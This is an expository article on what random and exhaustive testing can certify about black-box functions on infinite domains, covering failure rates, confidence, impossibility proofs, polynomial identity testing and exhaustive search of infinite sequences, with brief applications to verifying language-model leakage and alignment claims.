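# Random testing of a black-box function on an infinite input domain, and what Hoeffding's inequality lets it certify

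## What does it mean to test a black-box function?

In random testing, a chance process picks inputs for a program, the program runs on them, and someone or something marks each output right or wrong. It suits programs that a tester can run but cannot usefully read. If a program accepts infinitely many inputs, no finite number of correct answers proves that every answer is correct, unless the tester knows something more about the program. But the tester can use random runs to calculate a limit on how often the program goes wrong on inputs picked the same way. One standard way to calculate that limit is Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 theorem about how far the average of a sample strays from the true average.

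### The function, its inputs and the judge

A function assigns one output to each input in its domain, the set of inputs it accepts. A black-box function is one that the tester can run but does not look inside. A query is one run of the function on one input. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, describe a test in much the same way, as one execution on one input that produces one result and carries nothing over from earlier runs, so a repeated input always gives the same result.

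Many real programs store state or depend on what else the machine is doing. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, therefore defines "input" broadly enough to include everything that affects the result, including stored state. A whole session with an interactive program can then count as a single input.

Suppose a routine is meant to return the square root of any number x from 0 to 1. It is correct everywhere except on an interval of width 0.0001, where it adds 0.1 to the right answer. The tester does not know that this interval exists.

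The judge is the rule that decides whether an output is right for its input (software engineers call it a test oracle). A square root is easy to check by squaring the output and comparing it with x, an example that Strigini and Littlewood give. The judge must also reject negative outputs, because −0.5 squares to 0.25 just as 0.5 does. It must tolerate a small discrepancy because computers round, and this lets some small errors through. With a tolerance of 0.000000000001 on the square, for example, the judge accepts 0.000001 as the square root of 0.

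Judges are less reliable for harder tasks. For example, a sorting program could lose half the entries in a list and still pass a judge that checks only whether the output is in order. The failure set is the set of all inputs on which the judge would reject the function's output. Every claim about failures is therefore relative to the judge, and more tests will not reveal an error that the judge cannot detect. For the square root, a judge with a sensible tolerance is good enough that the failure set is the hidden interval.

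### Two sizes of infinity

The integers are infinite but countable, because we can list them as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, with every integer at some finite place in the list. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, because every such list leaves some of them out. Given any list of them, we can construct a new number whose nth decimal digit is 5 if the nth number on the list has a 4 in that place, and 4 otherwise. The new number differs from the nth number on the list in the nth digit, for every n, so it is not on the list.

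A tester with unlimited time could work through the integers and eventually reach any given one, but no sequence of queries would reach every real number. The difference matters less for a tester who has to stop, because infinitely many inputs remain untested in both cases.

A computer can't represent all the real numbers because, as Strigini and Littlewood point out, a computer variable can take only finitely many values. But the usual 64-bit format has about 4.6 quintillion values between 0 and 1, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need some 146 years to finish, so treating the domain as infinite loses very little.

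### How often the function fails

A tester who picks inputs at random needs a rule for how likely each input is to come up. That rule is the test distribution. The uniform distribution on [0,1] gives stretches of equal width an equal chance. The failure rate, p, is the probability that the function fails on one input X drawn from a stated distribution. With F for the failure set,

p = Pr(X ∈ F).

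Under uniform sampling, the chance of landing in an interval equals its width, so the square-root routine fails with probability p = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 runs on average.

That figure depends on both the routine and the distribution of its inputs. The inputs a function receives in actual use have their own distribution, the use distribution, known in the software literature as the operational profile. Suppose the program that calls the routine sends it only numbers spread evenly over a stretch of width 0.01. The failure rate in use is then 0.0001/0.01, or one in 100, if the hidden interval lies inside that stretch, and zero if it lies outside.

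Some of the literature defines the failure rate without naming an input distribution. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines it as the proportion of failure-causing inputs among all possible inputs, which amounts to a uniform distribution over a finite domain. On an infinite domain, this proportion is undefined until someone chooses a distribution. The integers have no uniform distribution, because equal probabilities for infinitely many integers add up to zero or infinity, never one. The survey also distinguishes the failure rate from the failure pattern, which is the shape and location of the failure set. Under a uniform distribution, one interval of width 0.0001 and ten thousand scattered intervals of width 0.00000001 have the same failure rate but different patterns.

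Independent draws are test inputs that all come from the same distribution and do not affect one another. Their probabilities multiply, so the chance that n independent tests all miss the failure set is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 uniform tests of the square-root routine, this chance is about 0.90. The observed failure rate is the share of tests that fail. It will rarely equal p exactly, and the margin, t, is the gap between the two that the tester will allow.

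### Three questions about one routine

Someone who asks whether a program works may want to know whether it is correct on every input. The square-root routine is not, and a single failing query would show this. Finitely many passes could not prove a routine correct by themselves. That would take a proof about the code, or enough outside knowledge of how the function can behave that finitely many checks suffice. Even a failure rate of exactly zero would not be enough. A routine that is wrong only at x = 0.5 is incorrect, but its failure rate under uniform sampling is zero because a single point has no width.

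A tester may instead want to know how often the function fails under a given distribution. Independent draws from that distribution are the natural evidence for this. If the tester selects inputs in some other way, Frankl and colleagues warn, the chance of a failure during testing "bears no necessary relation" to the chance in operation.

The person may instead be asking whether someone could find an input on which the function fails. The answer depends on who is looking. Someone guessing uniformly at random needs 10,000 tries on average to hit the hidden interval, while the programmer who put it there needs only one. Searching for a failure provides evidence on this question. Finding one answers it, but an unsuccessful search mainly shows that the methods used didn't find a failure with the effort spent.

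Searching for failures and measuring their frequency call for different inputs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, observe that a tester hunting for failures is right to use peculiar inputs, but that confidence in daily performance comes only from inputs that mimic daily use. Suppose a programmer suspects trouble around x = 0.25, where the routine switches between two methods of calculation, and draws every test from a stretch of width 0.01 around that point. If the hidden interval lies there, each test has a one-in-100 chance of exposing it, a hundred times better than uniform sampling; otherwise the chance is zero. Either way, the observed share of failures does not estimate the one-in-10,000 rate.

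Sampling is as serious a way to test a program as searching for failures. Frankl and colleagues show that a search can waste its effort on failures that almost never occur in use, so the method that finds the most failures may still deliver the less reliable program. They also concede that when failures in use are extremely rare, only a search might improve the program further. Even then, it cannot show how reliable the program has become.

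How much evidence a clean sample provides also depends on how rare the failure is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates a threshold rate of harm for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. Above that rate, a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below it, no fixed benchmark of feasible size supplies the required evidence of safety.

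### Three ways to choose the inputs

A deterministic test plan is a list of inputs chosen in advance. For the square-root routine, it might be the 10,001 points 0, 0.0001, 0.0002 and so on up to 1. This plan is certain to expose the hidden interval, because any interval of width 0.0001, ends included, contains at least one of the points. But a slightly narrower interval can fit between two neighbouring points, and then every repetition of the plan will miss it. Someone who knew the list could even build a routine that is right at all 10,001 points and wrong everywhere else.

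In an adaptive plan, each input depends on the results so far. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* that fuzzers, which are programs that test software with large numbers of generated inputs, tend to adjust their choices to reach as much of the code as possible. On the square-root routine, adapting doesn't help until the first failure, because a correct square root at one point gives no hint of where the wrong ones are. After that, it is very efficient. Starting from a failing input and a passing one 0.001 away, a tester who keeps halving the gap can locate an edge of the interval to within a billionth in about twenty queries. But these queries aren't independent, and most of them land close to the edge of the failure set by design, so the number that fail can't be used to estimate p.

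A randomised plan draws its inputs from the test distribution, ideally after the function is final, so that nobody can arrange the failures around the test points. It gives up the certainty of the grid. Ten thousand uniform draws miss the hidden interval with probability 0.37, where the grid of about the same size never does. In return, the probability calculation holds for a failure set of any shape, whether one interval or ten thousand slivers, and the tester needs to know nothing about it beforehand. (A plan can also be randomised and adaptive at once. The simple calculation with independent draws then no longer applies.)

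### What "95% confidence" refers to

Any random sample can mislead, and confidence describes how often a testing method does so. Suppose a tester decides in advance to run a zero-failure test on 3,000 independent inputs. If every output passes, the tester issues a certificate: "with 95% confidence, the failure rate under this distribution is at most 0.001". If any output fails, the tester issues nothing.

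A routine with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 passes all 3,000 tests with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5%. A worse routine passes less often still. So whatever routine arrives, the chance that the tester issues a false certificate for it is below 5%. The general form is confidence 1 − δ: the probability, over the random choice of tests, that the method gives a true bound. Here δ, the chance of error, is 0.05. (Issuing nothing counts as the bound "at most 1", which is always true.)

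The square-root routine, with its error rate of 0.0001, passes about 74% of the time. When it passes, its certificate is true even though the routine is still wrong on the hidden interval.

The certificate's 95% confidence describes the testing method, not the probability that this particular routine meets the limit. If a tester checks 10,000 routines that all have a failure rate of 0.0011, slightly over the limit of 0.001, about 370 pass by luck, and all 370 certificates are false. If the tester checks 10,000 flawless routines, all of them pass and every certificate is true. The method has at least 95% confidence in both cases, and the holder of a certificate cannot tell from it which group the routine came from. Once the tests are over, no chance remains, since the routine's failure rate is a fixed number that either is or is not at most 0.001. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence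 intervals* makes the same distinction in general terms, between a procedure, which is random, and the one interval it produced, which is not.

Trained people often misinterpret statistical results. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read such results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. More experienced respondents did no better. Critics have objected to the questionnaire's wording, so 2% may understate how many people understand these intervals. But in surveys that asked other questions, American medical residents and nursing faculty answered correctly only 12% to 46% of the time.

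To calculate the probability that the routine is good, the tester has to know or assume what the pile contained before testing. If it held 9,900 of the routines that are slightly over the limit and 100 flawless ones, the tester would issue roughly 365 false certificates and 100 true ones, so a certificate picked at random would have about a 22% chance of being true. Statisticians call the assumed make-up of the pile a prior, and they call methods that start from a prior Bayesian.

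Strigini and Littlewood generally prefer Bayesian methods, for a persuasive reason. They imagine two components with the same reliability target, one small and written by a competent team, the other large and from a company known for poor work. The same number of passed tests would give the same confidence level for both, although any sensible person would want more evidence about the second. Bayesian methods can take this difference into account through a prior, but the prior may be hard to settle. Strigini and Littlewood suggest that customer and supplier may have to negotiate it and, if they cannot agree, adopt the more pessimistic view. A confidence level needs no prior, which is a large part of its appeal, but without one it cannot give the probability people want, which is the probability that the component meets its target.

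## Why can no finite set of checks confirm a function everywhere?

A certificate bounds how often a function fails, but it doesn't show that the function is correct on every input. If the function is a black box with an infinite domain, no finite number of passed tests can show this, however well the tester chooses them. For any finite set of tests, we can construct a faulty function that passes all of them.

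### A faulty function that passes every test

Let f be a flawless square-root routine on [0,1], and take any deterministic plan, with its list of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The tester runs the plan on f, gets n correct outputs and declares the routine correct everywhere. (If n correct outputs would not lead to this verdict, the plan cannot confirm anything.)

The list is finite and the domain is not, so the list leaves out at least one input. Call it x*, and define another routine, g, by

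g(x) = f(x) for every x other than x*, and g(x*) = f(x*) + 0.1.

The tester runs the same plan on g. Because x* is not on the list, all n outputs are the same as before. Following the same rule, the tester must again declare the routine correct everywhere, but this time the verdict is false. For the grid of 10,001 points, x* could be 0.00005, halfway between the first two points.

An adaptive plan does no better. After running it on f, we can choose x* from the inputs it did not query. When the tester runs the same plan on g, the first query is the same because it comes before any answers. The answer is also the same, so the next query is too, and so on until the plan stops. In fact, a correct routine returns exactly the square roots the tester expected, so the tester could have worked out every query beforehand.

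The proof needs only one unqueried input, so it works for any finite n, on the integers as well as the real numbers. It assumes that the black box might contain g. If outside knowledge rules g out, finitely many tests may be enough. For example, *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that they are enough if the program under test and a correct program both belong to a known finite set.

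### Finite domains

On a finite domain, a tester can in principle check every input, and without outside knowledge must do so to confirm the function everywhere. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, ask what it takes to certify that a language model never reveals a protected piece of text. In the black-box version, an unknown deterministic function marks each of N inputs as leaking or not, and the tester can learn about the function only by querying it. A deterministic procedure that is sound (it never passes a leaking function) and complete (it always passes a clean one) must query all N inputs before it can return "SAFE". If it skipped one input, it could not distinguish a clean function from one that leaks only at that input. Feng and Stiller present this as a standard textbook bound.

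Choosing inputs at random saves few queries if the function may fail on as few as one input in the whole domain. A tester who queries B different inputs, picked uniformly from a domain of N, finds a single leaking input with probability B/N. To find it with 95% probability in a domain of 4,096 prompts, the tester has to query 3,892 of them.

Whether exhaustive testing is practical depends on N. The table assumes a billion tests a second. Its last row concerns language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words).

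| Domain | Number of inputs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit value | 2³², about 4.3 billion | about 4 seconds |
| Two 27-bit integers | 2⁵⁴, about 18 quadrillion | about 208 days |
| One 64-bit value | 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion | about 585 years |
| Prompts of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁰ | more than 10⁴⁵³ years |

The pair of 27-bit integers comes from *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra discussed a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two such integers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

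The machine would perform almost none of those multiplications in its lifetime, but Dijkstra argued that all of them should be right because nobody knows in advance which few it will have to perform. That is a good reason to want correctness everywhere. It is somewhat weaker when the use distribution is known, since the user may then be able to accept a small failure rate.

Dijkstra concluded that nobody could convincingly demonstrate the multiplier's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope was to look inside. He added a corollary that became famous: testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence". The same sentence appears in *Structured programming*, a working paper he dated August 1969. His reason, given just before it, is that programs have far too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness.

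Taken literally, the sentence is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on it, notes that a tester can prove a function on a finite domain correct by trying every input. A thousand machines, each running a billion tests a second, could now do this for Dijkstra's own example in about five hours. Faster machines still couldn't test every input in an infinite domain, and they would help very little with the 100-token prompts.

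### Why one failure counts for more than a million passes

A single exception makes the claim "the routine is right on every input" false. If the tester happens to run the square-root routine on an input inside its hidden interval, the output is 0.1 too high, which refutes the claim even if a million other inputs pass. A pass rules out only the functions that fail at that particular input, so the routine could still fail at others.

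The imbalance between proof and refutation comes from the form of the claim. It is reversed for the claim "the routine returns 0.5 for at least one input". One run that returns 0.5 at x = 0.25 proves this claim, but on an infinite domain, no finite number of other outputs could refute it.

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) generalize this in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*. They call a requirement a prohibition if it forbids some behaviour, such as ever giving a wrong answer, and an obligation if it demands some behaviour, such as offering a certain feature. They prove that, apart from trivial requirements that all systems or no systems meet, every requirement that tests can refute is a prohibition and every requirement that tests can verify is an obligation. Tests can therefore establish some positive claims, contrary to folklore.

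Their version of Dijkstra's remark holds for any number of inputs. A run shows that a system can behave in a certain way, but not that it can't also behave in another. If a program may return different outputs for the same input, testing can't settle its behavior even on a domain with one input. Feng and Stiller's bound of N queries therefore requires the function to be deterministic.

A test can refute a function only if the function produces an output and the judge is correct to reject it. If the function runs forever on some input, the tester can observe only that it hasn't finished yet. Testers usually set a time limit and count a late answer as a failure. This is sensible, but it changes the requirement from a correct answer to a correct answer within the limit.

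Having a program's complete description does not remove the imbalance either. Anyone can check that a prompt makes a deterministic model leak by running the model on it. Feng and Stiller show that there cannot be a short, quickly checkable certificate that no prompt leaks for every safe model unless NP and co-NP are the same class of problems. (NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs, and co-NP contains those whose "no" answers do.) Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ. Feng and Stiller also identify restricted kinds of model that are easy to certify, so the difficulty applies to models in general but not to every kind.

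### Choosing tests by reading the program

Someone who can read the program might hope to find a small set of tests that is sure to reveal an error if the program has one. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a test set with this guarantee reliable. In one sense such a set always exists. If the program is wrong, a single failing input will do, and if it is right, any set will do. An early paper by Hamlet likewise proves that some finite test sets can stand in for an unlimited number of inputs, but the proof does not show how to construct them.

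Howden proved that no mechanical procedure can produce a reliable finite set of tests for every program. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. For any program M, we can write a routine that takes a whole number k, runs M for k steps, and returns 1 if M has finished by then and 0 if it has not. If the specification says that the routine should always return 0, the routine is correct exactly when M runs forever. Given a procedure that produced a reliable finite set of tests for this routine, we could determine whether M ever finishes by running the tests and checking whether any of them returns 1.

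The construction of g shows that a tester who cannot look inside the box cannot confirm even one function on an infinite domain. Howden's result applies to testers who can read the code. They may well succeed with a particular program, but no single method works for all programs.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, describe the standard goal of testing as finding a finite set of inputs such that any program that is correct on the set is correct everywhere. They say this conclusion is so strong that, for all but trivial classes of programs, no mechanical procedure can decide whether it holds. They proposed a weaker conclusion, that a program that passes is either correct or so badly wrong that no competent programmer would have written it.

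### What uncountability adds

Even an endless list of queries omits some real numbers between 0 and 1, so it can miss the input where g is wrong.

No finite set of checks can confirm a function everywhere, even if the tester picks inputs at random and adapts along the way. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) uses this fact to study whether tests can show that a learning algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one example from its training data rarely changes its predictions by much. The proof relies on a point that has zero probability of coming up at any stage of testing. Such a point exists in any uncountable domain. A single random query can give at most ten values a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred values a probability of a hundredth or more, and so on, so it gives positive probability to only countably many values. The same is true of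 an endless sequence of queries taken together, which leaves some values in the domain with zero probability of ever being queried.

Kim and Barber's testers also have only a limited sample from an unknown data distribution, which makes even stability, itself a statement about probabilities, hard to certify. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend the analysis to finite and countable data spaces and find that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only method valid for all algorithms.

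On an uncountable domain, a function can also fail infinitely often in every interval and still have a failure probability of zero. Suppose a square-root routine is wrong at every fraction in [0,1] and correct everywhere else. The fractions are countable, so we can list them and cover the first with an interval of width 0.0005, the next with one of width 0.00025, and so on, halving each time. The total width is at most 0.001, and we can make it as small as we like by starting with a narrower interval, so the fractions have probability zero under the uniform distribution. A random sample from that distribution, even an endless one, will miss them all with probability one.

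On a computer, the routine in this example would fail every test, because every number that the usual 64-bit format can hold is a fraction. But probability-zero failures are possible on real machines too. Python's standard generator of random numbers between 0 and 1 returns only multiples of 1/2⁵³, which leaves out about 99.8% of the values that the format can represent in that range. One of the missing values is the number that Python stores for 0.1. A routine that is wrong only at that value would pass every test drawn from this generator, then fail on an input of 0.1. If the calling program often uses that value, the routine could fail often in use even though its failure rate under the test distribution is exactly zero.

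### What random tests can offer instead

Random tests cannot confirm that a function is correct on an infinite domain, even when every input has some chance of being tested. Suppose a randomised plan makes at most n queries and declares a faulty function correct at most 5% of the time, whatever the fault. When the plan runs on a correct function f, the inputs' probabilities of being queried add up to at most n, because their sum is the average number of different inputs queried. Since there are infinitely many inputs, some must have probabilities as close to zero as we like.

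If g's fault is at one of those inputs, the plan hardly ever tests that input, so it declares f and g correct almost equally often. It declares g correct at most 5% of the time, and because we can make the difference as small as we like, the same limit applies to f. A tester could do just as well by ignoring the program and declaring it correct at random 5% of the time. With n tests on a finite domain of N inputs, the same argument gives a limit of 5% plus n/N, so the tests help only in proportion to the share of the domain they cover.

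Random tests can, however, bound the failure rate. A fixed list of tests can't do this without further knowledge of the routine, because a routine that is right on the list and wrong everywhere else passes every test, yet its failure rate under the uniform distribution is 1. If the tester draws inputs uniformly after the routine is final, such a routine almost surely fails the first test.

Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, argued for a probabilistic approach by distinguishing the aims of testing. What he called an "absolute" theory seeks carefully chosen tests that prove a program correct. Hamlet accepted that this had worked for restricted programming languages and for programs whose correct form is partly known, but in general a finite number of tests cannot determine a program's behaviour on infinitely many inputs. "Debugging" theories seek tests that expose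 common mistakes. These tests are useful, but a hostile programmer who knew them could adjust a faulty program to pass.

When a program has passed all its tests and is about to be released, we still need to know how much confidence those tests justify. An absolute theory is of little use here, because under it nearly every such set of tests is inadequate and there is no way to distinguish better sets from worse ones.

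Hamlet's own theory was wrong to claim that passing a certain number of random tests would guarantee correctness with, say, 99% probability, with no assumptions about how likely faults are or how people will use the program. A routine that is wrong only at x = 0.5 is a counterexample, since it almost surely passes any number of uniform tests on [0,1]. Hamlet had borrowed a theorem from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about how many samples it takes to detect the different kinds of object in a collection. The theorem assumes that each trial succeeds with at least some minimum probability, but failures can be rarer than any such minimum.

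## When can finitely many checks settle an infinite domain?

Finitely many tests alone cannot rule out the faulty routine g, which differs from a correct one at a single untested input. But a tester who already knows enough about the black box to exclude such functions can sometimes prove it correct on every input with a few runs.

### Polynomials

Suppose the tester knows that a routine computes a polynomial in x of degree at most d, which is a sum of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on up to xᵈ. Suppose the right answer is also a polynomial of this kind. If the two agree at d + 1 different points, they agree everywhere. Their difference is again a polynomial of degree at most d, and such a polynomial has at most d zeros unless it is zero everywhere. (Each zero r contributes a factor x − r, and more than d of these factors would make the degree too high.)

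Three checks prove that (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 for every x, because neither side has degree above 2. Both sides equal 1 at x = 0, 4 at x = 1 and 9 at x = 2.

The proof fails with only d points, because adding (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x_d) to a correct polynomial changes its value everywhere except at the test points. For the same reason, the tester has to know a limit on the degree. If the degree could be anything, for any finite list of tests some wrong polynomial would pass them all.

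The square root is not a polynomial, so this method can't certify the square-root routine. But it shows how much restricting the function can help. A polynomial routine could not be wrong only inside an interval of width 0.0001, because if it were right everywhere outside the interval, it would have to be right inside too.

The proof also needs exact arithmetic. If the judge tolerates small discrepancies, a polynomial of degree 20 can be within the tolerance at 21 equally spaced points but wrong by thousands of times the tolerance somewhere between them.

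With several variables, counting agreements is no longer enough. The polynomial x − y is zero at the infinitely many points where x equals y, but it isn't zero everywhere. If no variable appears with a power above d, it is enough to pick d + 1 values for each variable and test every combination. For ten variables and d = 10, however, that takes 11¹⁰ runs, or about 26 billion.

Random inputs require far fewer checks. If each variable's value is drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, then by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma a polynomial that is not zero everywhere evaluates to zero with probability at most d/|S|. Here |S| is the number of values in S, and d is now the total degree, the largest sum of powers in any one term. With d = 10 and a million values in S, a single random point misses a wrong polynomial with probability at most 1 in 100,000, and two independent points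 both miss it with probability at most 1 in ten billion.

The proof for two variables shows where the bound comes from. If i is the highest power of x in the polynomial, the coefficient of xⁱ is a nonzero polynomial in y of degree at most d − i. It has at most d − i zeros, so a random y makes it vanish with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If it doesn't vanish, fixing y leaves a polynomial in x of degree exactly i, and a random x is one of its zeros with probability at most i/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of variables.

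Random testing normally can't establish correctness because failures may be arbitrarily rare. In the example with a million values, however, a polynomial routine is either right everywhere or wrong on at least 99.999% of the possible test points. Hamlet's argument for "probable correctness" lacked such a minimum failure rate.

DeMillo and Lipton (1978) published a version of the Schwartz-Zippel lemma in *A probabilistic remark on algebraic program testing*, a year before Jack Schwartz and Richard Zippel. Lipton (2009) recounts in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that Schwartz and Zippel presented their versions one after the other at the same conference in 1979. Zippel's bound is hard to compare with the others because it uses the highest power of each variable instead of the total degree. Zippel, who was working on software for symbolic algebra, also reported how long the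 test took on a real system.

The method applies well beyond school algebra because a wide range of computations can be rewritten as polynomial identities, as Cook (2026) notes in *Spot checking polynomial identities*. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, rely heavily on this.

### Functions that cannot change quickly

A tester who doesn't know the form of a function may still know a limit on how fast it changes. Suppose q(x) is a safety margin on [0,1] that must never fall below zero, and moving the input by some distance changes q by at most that distance. If the tester divides [0,1] into intervals of width h and tests the midpoint of each, every x is within h/2 of a tested point, so q(x) is at least the value measured at that point minus h/2. If all the measured values are h/2 or more, q is non-negative on the whole domain.

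Suppose the squared output of a square-root routine must always be within 0.01 of the input x. Call the squared output minus x the discrepancy. The margin q is then 0.01 minus the size of the discrepancy. If the tester knows that the discrepancy changes no faster than x, a hundred tests at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995 can show that the routine meets the requirement for every x from 0 to 1. It does if no test shows a discrepancy larger than 0.005 in size.

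The routine with the hidden interval exceeds the limit on how fast its output can change, since the output jumps by 0.1 at the interval's edge. A routine within the limit could not have such an error only in a tiny interval. If the discrepancy were 0.1 at one point, it could shrink only gradually on either side, so the routine would violate the requirement at every input less than 0.09 away.

A negative value of q at any test refutes the requirement. Values between zero and h/2 leave the question open, so the tester needs a finer grid. If q can change up to L times as fast as x, the measured values must be at least Lh/2.

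This is practical for one input but quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With k inputs, each between 0 and 1, the tester needs a point at the center of every cube of side h, or (1/h)ᵏ points. (The threshold remains h/2 if the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one coordinate.) With ten inputs and h = 0.1, the tester needs 10¹⁰ tests, which take about 317 years at one test a second. With twenty inputs, the tests would take more than 3,000 years at a billion a second.

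Choosing the points more cleverly doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose q equals h/2 everywhere, and some point x* is more than h/2 from every test. Another function could match q at every test and fall below zero at x* without exceeding the speed limit. To rule this out, every point must be within h/2 of a test. Each test covers a cube of side h and volume hᵏ, so covering the domain takes at least (1/h)ᵏ tests. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either, because every test returns the same value.

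### Searching every infinite sequence

The infinite sequences of 0s and 1s are uncountable, by the same diagonal argument that works for the real numbers. Yet in 1990 the computer scientist Ulrich Berger wrote a program that checks all of them in finite time. In *Exhaustible Sets in Higher-Type Computation*, Escardó (2008) worked out which other infinite sets can be checked this way and traced the mathematics back to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

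The thing to check is a predicate, a program that takes an infinite sequence and answers yes or no. It might answer yes if the fourth digit equals the seventh, for example. No program can take in an infinite sequence all at once, so the predicate reads digits one at a time, as many as it needs. The search has to find a sequence that gets a yes or establish that there is none. (To verify a routine, a tester would search for a sequence on which the judge rejects the output.)

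If the predicate halts, it has read only finitely many digits, and every other sequence that starts with those digits gets the same answer. A predicate that always halts therefore can't single out one sequence, so the construction of g no longer works. Suppose a routine reads the binary digits of x and is supposed to be wrong only on 0.1000…, which is one half. On that input, it would have to check that every later digit is zero, so it would never produce an output.

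The predicate may need to read more digits of some sequences than of others, but a single limit holds for all sequences. We call a finite string of digits undecided if the predicate may need to read beyond it. If there were undecided strings of every length, infinitely many of them would start with the same digit, 0 or 1. Infinitely many of those would share the same second digit, and so on. These shared digits would form an infinite sequence on which the predicate never reaches an answer, but we assumed that it always halts.

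So for some number n, the first n digits always decide the answer, and checking 2ⁿ strings covers uncountably many sequences. This argument relies on a property called compactness. Escardó describes compact sets as behaving, in many respects, as if they were finite.

Berger's program doesn't need n as an input. It builds a candidate sequence digit by digit. The first digit is 0 if some sequence starting with 0 satisfies the predicate, and 1 otherwise. To check this, the program runs the same search on the digits after the 0, then tests the predicate on 0 followed by the digits it finds. It chooses the later digits in the same way.

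The recursion ends because the program computes a digit only when the predicate reads it. With the first digit fixed, at most n − 1 further digits can affect the result, so each nested search is smaller than the one that started it. When no further digits can affect the result, the predicate returns it without starting another search. At the end, the program runs the predicate on the finished candidate. If the result is no, then no sequence satisfies the predicate.

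The same search can decide whether two programs give equal outputs on every infinite sequence. In *Seemingly impossible functional programs*, on the blog Mathematics and Computation, Escardó timed several versions of the search on a laptop. The simplest took about a minute to show that a program returning digit 10 of its input differs from one returning digit 20. A better version compared digit 2³⁰⁰ with digit 2⁴⁰⁰ too quickly to measure, but it slowed down on programs that read several digits. Escardó expects practical uses to need algorithms designed for particular problems.

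No such program is possible for the natural numbers. Escardó notes that a set of natural numbers allows exhaustive search only if it is finite. A program can read a whole natural number and then stop, so it can give one number a different answer from all the others. If we could search all the natural numbers for a k such that program M finishes within k steps, we could determine whether any given M ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible in general.

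So an uncountable domain can be searchable. The natural numbers also become searchable if we add a single point, infinity. We can write the number k as k zeros followed by endless ones, and infinity as endless zeros. A predicate that always halts must halt on the endless zeros too, say after reading n of them. It then gives the same answer for every number from n upwards, which leaves only the numbers below n to check. If M never finishes, the predicate about M does not always halt, because on the endless zeros it runs M forever.

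The function must therefore be deterministic, access its input only by reading digits, and halt on every infinite sequence, including sequences that no program could generate. In *Seemingly impossible programs in Lean* (2026), Breitner used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that a version of the search halts and gives the right answer. The proof covers only predicates for which a sufficient number of digits exists. Breitner left open how to prove the same for one of Escardó's much faster versions.

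### A threshold that one query can test

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that an AI system's alignment can't be formally certified over an unlimited range of inputs. She defines an aligned system as one whose score on some stated objective is high enough. One of her two main theorems concerns how hard the computation is. The other is that a verification procedure that is sound and runs in a reasonable time can't also be complete, because it makes only finitely many queries.

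Agarwal illustrates both theorems with systems that take a number x from 0 to 1. A system with threshold θ returns 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, which means it returns 1 on at least 95% of the domain. She compares an aligned system with threshold 0.04 and a misaligned one with threshold 0.06. If all the queries fall outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06, both systems give the same answers, and she concludes that no finite verifier can distinguish them.

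But the verifier chooses the queries and knows that the limit is 0.05. A single query at x = 0.05 returns 1 for her aligned system and 0 for her misaligned one. For any threshold, an output of 1 means that the threshold is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. An output of 0 means that the threshold is at least 0.05, so the system is misaligned unless its threshold is exactly 0.05.

Finitely many queries can't settle that last case. Whatever points above 0.05 the tester tries, a system whose threshold lies between 0.05 and the lowest of them gives the same answers as the system at 0.05. A sound verifier must therefore reject both. But this is only one system out of a continuum, and it is a problem only because the example counts a threshold of exactly 0.05 as aligned. If aligned meant a threshold strictly below 0.05, one query would always give the right verdict.

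Agarwal also argues that, for some position of the limit, a sound verifier using only n queries must wrongly reject all the aligned systems in an interval of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)). Her proof chooses the limit after the queries are fixed, as if the verifier had to test a requirement without knowing it. It also assumes that the queries don't depend on earlier answers. With 30 queries, her bound makes the interval of wrongly rejected systems at least about 0.016 wide, but a tester who uses each answer to choose the next query can locate any threshold to within a billionth by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

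The general theorem assumes that, for any finite set of queries, two systems exist that answer them identically but have different alignment scores. The proof then takes one system to be aligned and the other not. This doesn't follow, since scores of 0.97 and 0.98 differ but both meet a standard of 0.95.

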